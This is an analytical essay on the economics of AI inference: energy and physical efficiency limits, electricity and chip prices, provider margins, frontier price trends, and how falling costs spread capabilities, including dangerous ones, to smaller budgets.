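Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. The factor for models is 71% divided by 23%, so it can grow by at most another factor of 1.4 before the model answers every question. The factor for chips may cover more than two years of progress, because Nvidia's data sheet for the older chip dates from 2019.

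Power also doesn't account for how long an answer takes. A chip that draws half the power but works half as fast scores twice as well on this measure, although it uses the same energy per answer. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided accuracy by energy instead, the gain was 18-fold, with chips contributing a factor of 5.9. That measure is closer to what a user pays for, but they ran one query at a time, and a data-centre chip gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handled 64 queries together.

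Neither measure shows how much less energy the same task needs each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better software cuts the computation needed for science questions 3.2-fold a year. If energy use falls in step with computation, and chips become 1.4 times more efficient each year, the energy needed for a given score falls roughly 4.5-fold a year. The software estimate is very uncertain, but even half that rate would lower the electricity floor more than tenfold in three years.

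Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements already in use, or nearly so, could further cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Longer answers may offset those savings. In their model, a billion queries a day need 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the queries become about 15 times as long, demand rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the improvements reduce it only to 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

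### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, known as Landauer's bound:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for one 16-bit operation, about 240 million times as much. But an operation involves many bits, and no ordinary chip could work close to the bound.

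In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a more realistic limit for the CMOS technology used in today's chips. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and even a simple 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. Each switch also charges a wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Engineers can shorten the wires and lower the voltage, but transistors become unreliable if the voltage is too low.

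Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all these quantities, and their central estimate of the limit was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, and the low and high ends of that range around 2033 and 2043.

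The estimate may be optimistic for inference because it mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues give 5 × 10^−12 joules as the typical energy needed to read one bit from memory. At that rate, reading the parameters and caches in the example with 64 users would take about 0.057 joules per token, while the arithmetic would take about 0.021 joules, even at their figure for 16-bit operations. Chips with 200 times more energy-efficient arithmetic would therefore save little unless reading memory also took much less energy.

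Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer, which could run each step backwards, would avoid it, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that physicists know of no fundamental minimum energy use for such machines. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computers out of their analysis because they would require very different chips. Models that need fewer calculations are a more practical way past the limit, since the calculations they skip use no energy.

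### Electricity prices and the wait for a connection

Efficiency is improving, but electricity prices have been rising. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American households to pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027, up from 16.5 cents in 2024. Industrial customers pay much less, but a 10% rise would bring Epoch AI's price to about 9.2 cents.

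Some regions have had much larger increases. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports that wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, while some observers blamed faulty demand forecasts. Texas has also attracted many data centres, but its prices rose much less.

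The table applies different electricity prices to Epoch AI's data centre. The lowest is the top of Baumgärtner and Farmer's range for solar power in 2050 if solar's growth slows, and it excludes the cost of batteries. The 11.5-cent price comes from the Aluminum Association, which says technology companies have agreed to pay it.

| Price per kWh | Yearly electricity bill | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
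| 1.5 cents | $0.11 billion | 1.3% |
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| 11.5 cents | $0.82 billion | 9% |
| 16.7 cents | $1.18 billion | 13% |

Doubling the price of electricity adds only 7% to the total cost. Getting enough power quickly is a bigger problem than paying for it. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that building a data centre takes 1 to 3 years, but the grid equipment to supply it can take 5 to 15. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and opposition from local residents, as obstacles.

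Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024. Their full range for 2030 is 9.5% to 15.3%.

Many developers plan to generate their own power. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres, totalling over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Only a small fraction were running or under construction. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

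This usually costs more than a grid connection, and *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) argues that the grid can also be fast enough. But if a finished one-gigawatt data centre stood without power for a year, its owner would waste nearly $8 billion in other costs. For the same money, the owner could pay double for electricity for 13 years.

Fuel is only part of the cost of on-site power. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts natural gas at $3.43 per million British thermal units in 2026. At that price, a generator that turns 35% of the gas's energy into electricity would use about 3.3 cents of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the cost is mostly equipment, which could become cheaper in the same way as chips.

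### Will electricity become most of the cost?

Current trends give little support to Altman's statement to the Senate that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy. Electricity is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, and chips are getting cheaper per watt so slowly that its share could take decades to reach half of the total. The prediction could still come true if robots make chips, servers and buildings far cheaper.

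Electricity's share of the cost of inference would then depend on its source. If robots made gas plants nearly free, the gas would still cost money, so electricity could become most of the total, much as the cost of coal put a floor under the cost of coal power. Solar panels need no fuel, so robots could make solar power cheaper along with the chips, and electricity might never reach half the total. If electricity cost 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the other costs of Epoch AI's data centre would have to fall about 75-fold for electricity to match them.

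### Will inference become too cheap to meter?

For ordinary chat, electricity is already too cheap to be worth measuring for each customer. Someone who sent 50 prompts a day, each using as much electricity as Google's median prompt, would use about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, costing 37 cents. Chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. Better software can keep lowering the price of a fixed level of capability for years without electricity ever becoming most of that price.

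Agents are different, because people can give them almost unlimited work. If a billion people each gave a coding agent one 150-watt-hour task a day, the agents would draw an average of 6.3 gigawatts. Companies would have good reason to meter that usage, even though each task would use only about a cent's worth of electricity.

A cyberattack that took as much computing as a thousand such coding tasks would use 150 kilowatt-hours, or about $12.50 of electricity. Almost any attacker could afford that, and the cost will fall as models and chips become more efficient. The cost of electricity is therefore too low to keep a dangerous capability expensive, unless the task takes far more computing than today's coding work.

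## Chip shortages, margins and longer tasks

Electricity is a small part of the cost of inference, so what users pay depends mostly on the price of chips, the provider's margin and the number of tokens a task takes. Any of these can keep users' bills from falling as fast as the technology improves.

### Token prices fell while chip rents rose

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, November 2026) reported that token prices and AI chip rents had moved in opposite directions that year. Its data came from Silicon Data, which tracks chip rents, and Ramp, which handles payments for businesses.

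EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives figures for one month. Some cloud companies had raised their prices by more in the summer, according to 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

| Price | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, average weighted by use | −39% | October to November 2026 | EconoTimes |
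| Renting an A100 | +4.4% | October to November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Renting an H100 | +6.7% | October to November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Renting a B200 | +10.9% | October to November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Renting a B200 | About +20% | First half of 2026 | 潘 |
| Chips on demand from Nebius | About +30% | On 1 June 2026 | 潘 |
| Reserved blocks of chip time from Amazon | About +20% | On 1 July 2026 | 潘 |

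The 39% fall overstates how much sellers cut their prices, because an average weighted by use also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. EconoTimes mentions rising use of Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose names suggest light, cheap versions. It doesn't say which marketplace the figures cover.

The rise in rents for old chips is more surprising, because the A100 dates from 2020 and computing hardware normally loses value every year. By the summer of 2026, rents for Nvidia's older chips had risen more than 20% in a year, but had levelled off in the latest month. An executive at one AI developer told The Information that prices had doubled within a month or two and then partly fallen back.

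Expensive memory was a large part of the problem. The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (2026) reported in June that ordinary memory chips for personal computers had risen from $100 to $300 in six months. The companies that make these chips also make the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips. Pressure on prices had eased in places by November, when the spot price of a common memory chip rose only 1.7% over the month and the price of flash storage fell 15%.

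Server prices are still rising. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, cites an August Bloomberg report that server assemblers had warned customers of an increase of more than 15%. The reason given was the cost of memory, and the increase applies in many cases to systems shipping from early 2027. A full rack of GB300 chips cost about $5 million in the summer, so a 15% increase would add $750,000. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia is passing the cost on despite a gross margin of about 75%.

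These increases are small compared with the gains from software. If a chip's rent rises 20% in a year while better models and software triple the useful work it does, the cost per unit of work still falls 2.5-fold.

### How a chip can earn more while its tokens get cheaper

A chip's hourly revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Suppose a provider rents a chip for $4 an hour and sells 20 million tokens at 30 cents per million, earning $6. Better software then triples the output to 60 million tokens, and competition halves the price to 15 cents per million. The chip now earns $9 an hour, so the provider and its rivals would pay more than $4 an hour for another one. Factories can't supply many more chips at short notice, so the providers bid up the rent, and the chip's owner gets much of the gain from the software.

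This works only if customers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Suppose they buy

Q = k·p^(−ε)

tokens an hour, where p is the price, k is the size of the market, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If there are K chips and each produces N tokens an hour, the price settles where sales equal output, K·N. This gives

p = (k/(K·N))^(1/ε)

earnings per chip = p·N = (k/K)^(1/ε) · N^(1 − 1/ε)

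When ε is above 1, raising N lowers the price of a token and raises what each chip earns. If ε is 1.5, tripling N divides the price by 2.1 and raises earnings per chip by 44%. If ε is 0.5, it divides the price by nine, and earnings per chip fall to a third. Earnings per chip also rise whenever the market, k, grows faster than the number of chips, K.

When greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century study of coal. Phillips accepts that cheaper tokens have led to more use, but points out that investors need more dollars. He also notes that growth in spending on AI has slowed sharply. In the November figures from EconoTimes, token use rose 79% but spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October.

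Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 8% a month. If the November figures were typical of the whole market, spending per unit of computing stayed flat while rents rose by 4 to 11%, which would reduce margins for any company that rents chips to sell tokens. One month of data is weak evidence for this, and AI companies also rent chips for research, which can push up rents without any change in token sales.

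### Token demand and supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun.

The evidence for a current shortage depended on how much programmers use AI. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. About 14 million programmers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it as heavily as people at those two companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could easily supply that with short prompts, but they would fall well short of 4 billion a second with the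 very long prompts that coding agents often use.

The comparison of growth rates is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than rising rents are. The tenfold figure counts tokens that Google and other providers actually processed, so they must have had enough chips to process them. If use grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, either providers put idle chips to work or the average token moved to a model that needs about a third as much computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the size of the models behind these figures, so demand for large models at a constant price could have grown much more slowly than tenfold.

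Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from the largest models while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. The November figures fit the shift to smaller models, but list prices for the largest models have not clearly risen. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, while Sacra, a company research firm, lists the previous version at $50 in its profile *Anthropic*. Providers can also ration by reducing quotas, which makes the service worse without changing its price. Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic did this at peak hours.

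In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans expects the shortage to pass. He points out that at least a trillion dollars of spending on data centres is coming, and that the squeeze in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand for a single use, software development. If agents become equally popular in other kinds of office work, the shortage could last longer than he expects.

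### Serving a model and developing the next one

A company can sell every token for more than it costs to produce and still lose money, because it must also pay for research and for training its next model. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending shows this for Anthropic in 2025. Revenue was about $4.5 billion, while the computing needed to serve customers cost about $2.7 billion (60 cents per dollar of revenue) and training cost $4.1 billion (91 cents). These figures come from The Information's reporting, and some were projections made in December 2025.

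Better evidence appeared on 2 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies have to file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the filing for third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. Sacra gives the spending on computing and infrastructure, and the table below uses Sacra's totals and ratios to calculate that spending for the first two quarters of 2026.

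| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Even if Anthropic had used all of this computing to serve customers, its margin over the cost of computing would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The true margins must be higher, because some of the computing went into research. So on average, Anthropic sells tokens for well above the cost of the computing that produces them. Some subscribers may still use more computing than they pay for, but subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of its revenue.

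Besides paying for computing, Anthropic gives up part of its sales to cloud marketplaces. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) says that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Anthropic counts these sales gross, so its revenue includes whatever the marketplaces keep. If they kept a fifth of those sales, a figure chosen here for illustration, the minimum margin for the third quarter would drop from 42% to about 34%.

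Outside estimates of the margin vary widely. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, according to the economist Brad DeLong. At 70%, Anthropic would have spent about $3.5 billion on serving customers in the second quarter, leaving $2.1 billion of computing for research, which is plausible. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated a margin of 44% for the same quarter before the filing came out. That implies costs of $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing, so the estimate can be right only if it includes other costs, such as payments to the marketplaces. There is even less evidence about other companies. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, and that Moonshot sells the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at close to cost.

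The filing does not show why Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose so much. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token, whereas American oil producers have to report their average price and cost per barrel. Tokens may have become cheaper to produce, customers may have bought more expensive ones, or research may have taken a smaller share of the chips.

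### The cost of chips bought in a hurry

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter, and the company mainly blamed the chip shortage. It had bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, shrank from 19% to 15%.

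Anthropic has not said how much extra it paid. If it bought no short-term computing in the second quarter, a premium of about 50% would explain the whole drop. At long-term prices, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion, and revenue per dollar of computing would have been $2.07, almost the same as the quarter before. In this case, the shortage reduced the provider's profit but did not change its token prices.

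Price cuts cost Anthropic much less. According to the filing, cheaper new models and negotiated discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, with added pressure from cheap open-weight models. The price war had done little damage to Anthropic's revenue through September, though it may have intensified since.

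### How low a price war could go

Anthropic usually orders computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic's commitments come to $69.8 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, and about $895 billion over the next two decades.

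Once a provider has committed to pay for its chips, producing one more token on an idle chip costs little more than the electricity. If demand fell well short of the industry's commitments, competition could push token prices far below their full cost and, for a time, towards the cost of electricity. Altman's prediction could come true this way without robots. But prices that low would be a sign of overinvestment, and providers would stop buying chips until prices recovered. AI companies can also use idle chips for research, which gives them a reason not to sell tokens at very low prices.

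In the long run, prices have to cover the cost of chips, and also the cost of developing models unless investors keep paying for it. Evans thinks AI companies will probably become low-margin suppliers of a commodity. At margins of 42% to 70%, cutting prices to the cost of serving would lower token prices by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3, but only once. It would also remove the money that pays for new models, which have been the main reason the price of a given capability has fallen. A severe price war could therefore lower token prices at first but slow their decline afterwards.

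### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the price of running the best model available at each date. That price rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their science, mathematics and software benchmarks, although the price of achieving a fixed score fell.

In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but raising the score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the bill for the best result rises tenfold. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

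The range of 3 to 18 is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Growth at that pace can't last long. After five years, a task that cost $100 would cost $24,300 with threefold annual growth and $189 million with 18-fold growth, and hardly anyone would pay that. The trend comes from a period when developers had just discovered that longer reasoning improved results and were starting from very low spending per answer.

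### Does reinforcement learning create a lasting burden?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that frontier prices will have to keep rising. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows scores on a mathematics competition rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other shows them rising with more computing per answer.

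With 100 times as much computing per answer, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so reinforcement learning has to increase by about 100², or 10,000 times, to match a hundredfold increase in inference. (The rounding matters, since the scores themselves imply a factor of about 4,300.)

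Developers could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. In the essay version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that it added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning taught these models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, and he thinks most of the improvement came from this extra length. Training is a one-off cost, but if he is right, getting most of the improvement makes every answer cost about 30 times as much.

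Ord expects that further large increases in reinforcement learning will soon become impractical. Most future gains from this kind of training would then require reasoning that is orders of magnitude longer. The introduction to his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* adds that the cost of using AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If so, agents are becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replace.

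In reply, Denain of Epoch AI agrees that inference often gives a better return than more reinforcement learning, and that hard tasks often need more steps. But Ord's cost figures cover only models that were the best available at release. Denain estimates that the cost of any given capability then falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, if a complicated web interface cost $50,000 to build with the first AI capable of it, the same work would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

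Denain also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Training methods have improved since then. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope of an older one, though the study used far less computing than o1 did.

Separating the two prices resolves much of the disagreement. In the invented example below, the price of the best model's work triples each year, which is the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found. The price of each capability falls by a factor of seven each year after its release, which is within Denain's range.

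| Capability first available in | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Price in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $100 | $14 | $2 | $0.29 |
| Year 1 | – | $300 | $43 | $6 |
| Year 2 | – | – | $900 | $129 |
| Year 3 | – | – | – | $2,700 |

Each row falls steeply, as Denain says, while the price of the newest capability rises from $100 to $2,700, as Ord says.

A customer with a fixed budget can wait for each capability to get cheaper, but the wait gets longer. If the frontier price multiplies by g each year and a fixed capability gets cheaper by a factor of f, a capability released in year T comes down to $100 after

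T · ln(g)/ln(f) years.

If g is 3 and f is 7, someone with a fixed budget of $100 waits about 7 months for year 1's capability and 20 months for year 3's. If g is 18 instead, the waits are 18 months and four and a half years. Denain is right that each capability becomes affordable, but people with fixed budgets fall further behind the best models as long as frontier prices keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may concentrate among a smaller group of rich users and organisations.

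Ord's argument is weakest as a long-range forecast, since it depends on early charts from one company and better training could shift the slopes. Denain's argument depends on fixed-capability prices continuing to fall, and most of the evidence for that comes from short exam questions. Neither Ord nor Denain has good data on the price of long tasks done by agents. An agent that costs $900 is a bargain if it replaces a month of skilled work, and Denain notes that even a high initial price has to be compared with the cost of paying people to do the same work.

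### Gartner's forecast for 2030

The business research company Gartner (2026) forecast in March that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a fall of at least 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the 5- to 13-fold falls found for a fixed score. Gartner holds the size of the model constant, so its forecast leaves out the savings from smaller models that can do the same work.

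Gartner also expects providers to keep part of the savings. It says agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price customers pay per token fell tenfold, an agent's task in 2030 would cost between half and three times as much as a chatbot's task in 2025 on a model of the same size. Customers would also give agents many more tasks, so Gartner predicts that total spending on inference will rise. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast because Gartner sells the detailed analysis to its clients.

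Some heavy users are already trying to avoid rising bills. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of their work.

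## How price paths change the number of people who can afford a dangerous capability

Suppose the best model of the day can first carry out a certain cyberattack at a cost of C, and the price then falls by a factor of f each year. The attack comes within a budget of B after

ln(C/B) / ln(f) years.

The table applies this to a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, a price chosen only for illustration.

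| Path of the price | Years until $5,000 | Years until $500 | Years until $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold a year | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Falls 5-fold a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Falls 3-fold a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Falls 1.4-fold a year, from cheaper chips alone | 6.8 | 14 | 21 |
| Falls 5-fold a year towards a floor of $1,000 | 1.6 | Never | Never |

The better estimates for fixed test scores lie between the first two rows. The third row is also realistic. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the cheapest price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year.

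Electricity costs are unlikely to stop the price from falling below $1,000, since the power for a thousand of today's coding tasks costs about $12.50. The price would level off at $1,000 only if progress in models and chips stopped or the job needed something besides AI.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a wrong guess about the starting price has a limited effect on the dates. If the job costs $500,000 at first, each date in the 5-fold row comes 1.4 years later. A wrong guess about the rate matters more, since the wait for a $500 price is 1.8 years in the first row and 14 years in the fourth.

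The formula also assumes that prices fall at a steady rate, but Roodman found that they fall fastest just after a capability appears. If the factor by which prices fall each year declines evenly from 75 to 4.7 over two years and then stays there, the first hundredfold drop takes 1.4 years and the second takes another 2.8.

### More people and more attempts

How many people a lower price lets in depends on how many have each budget. Suppose a million people could spend $50,000 on an attack, ten million could spend $5,000 and a hundred million could spend $500. If one person in a million wants to do it, the number of willing attackers who can pay rises from one to a hundred as the price falls from $50,000 to $500. At fivefold a year, that takes less than three years. (All of these numbers are invented.)

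The growth has to slow once most people can afford the job. A fall from $5 to 5 cents adds few new attackers, but each of them can then try a hundred times as often. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success. If an attempt costs $50,000, an attacker with that budget can make only one. If the price falls to $500, the same attacker can make a hundred, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 63%.

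Real attempts are not independent. If the model lacks a skill that the attack needs, it will probably fail a hundred times for the same reason. Early failures may also alert the victim. Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but someone designing a pathogen cannot tell from the model's answer alone whether the design would work.

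### The access effect and the performance effect

Lower costs help rich users as well as poor ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model of training costs. They write the performance p that an investment of i dollars buys in year t as

p = f_t(i)

where the function f_t combines the price of chips with the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve, f_t(i) rises for every i. The access effect is that a given performance needs a smaller investment each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance each year, including for whoever spends the most.

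One example of the access effect is a program that sorts images with 93% accuracy. The cost of training one fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

The same reasoning applies to running a model. In the invented example below, the price of any capability falls by a factor of five each year. Capability X costs $50 million in year 0, and the more advanced capability Y costs 25 times as much.

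| Buyer | Budget | Can afford X after | Can afford Y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $10 million | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Medium-sized company | $100,000 | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 6.7 years | 8.7 years |

By the time the company can afford X, the developer has had Y for almost a year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to reach most dangerous capabilities before everyone else does.

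The individual is 5.7 years behind the developer for both capabilities, because the delay depends on the ratio of their budgets and on how fast prices fall (f), not on what the capability costs. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the delay would be 3.6 years. The faster prices fall, the less time there is between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads.

Being the first to develop a dangerous capability helps only if the developer notices it. Pilz and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release. Some may also first appear in small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much training computation as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

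The basic model also assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. The leaders' spending on training had been doubling about every two years. If prices fall fivefold a year and other budgets stay fixed, this growth adds about two and a half months to the delay each year. Leading developers also keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens the delay further.

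The third assumption fails in the other direction. Anyone can pay to use a leading model over the internet, and some developers publish their models' parameters, so users don't have to train their own. Spies or criminals may also steal the parameters. In each case, the relevant cost is that of running the model, which is usually a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

Leaders can also lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Once a model recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, more spending barely improves it, and others catch up. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, a leader with a far larger budget may be no better at it than an attacker.

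### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will nearly catch up even without a ceiling on any particular task. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text, and use a published scaling law:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the amount of training computation. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

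"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Each year, better algorithms make computation 2.8 times as effective and better chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, so the meek developer's effective computation grows 3.9-fold and the leader's 14-fold. The table applies the paper's equations to a leader who also starts at $1,000.

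| Year | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | How far the meek model is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader's extra billions improve its models less and less. Gundlach and colleagues predict this convergence.

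The last column shows the delay in years, which follows from the same growth rates and, in this model, never stops growing. In year 10, the meek model is only slightly worse than the leader's at predicting text, but the leader reached that level nearly five years earlier. If a dangerous capability appears at a certain loss, the time people have to prepare depends on this delay.

The paper predicts that people who only want to run a model will catch up with the leader much faster. It assumes that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times larger each year, which is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues later measured in their price study. A model nine times larger, trained on nine times as much text, takes 81 times as much computation to train. Counting better algorithms, the training computation behind the model a user can afford grows about 227-fold a year, compared with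 14-fold for the leader's. A user who can now only afford a model with a thousandth of the leader's training computation would be able to run the best model there is in two and a half years.

This version includes only the cost of a direct answer without long reasoning, so a user who can afford the leader's model may be unable to afford as much reasoning as the leader uses.

### Why loss may be a poor measure of danger

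Models with only a small difference in average loss can differ greatly in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic. Only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on it, so learning its rules barely changes a model's average loss, even though it gives the model a new ability.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the attack 13% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks of several steps, the leaders' advantage lasted longer.

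They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on text that other models wrote. The scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning and model-written text can teach a model skills that human text does not contain. In a contest such as one between hackers and defenders, a slightly stronger side may also win most of the time.

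The data available in 2025 were mixed. On a general knowledge test, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best model at any price. Among open-weight models of a fixed size, the gap seemed constant or growing. Convergence on a test is also weak evidence of convergence in ability, because the best models' scores cannot exceed 100%.

### How far behind open-weight models are

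Developers of open-weight models pay for the training and give away the result, so a user on a fixed budget can benefit from their spending. Researchers can measure how far these models lag behind the frontier.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a closed model had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. Raschka compared them only with models on public sale, so they may be further behind the models developers have in private.

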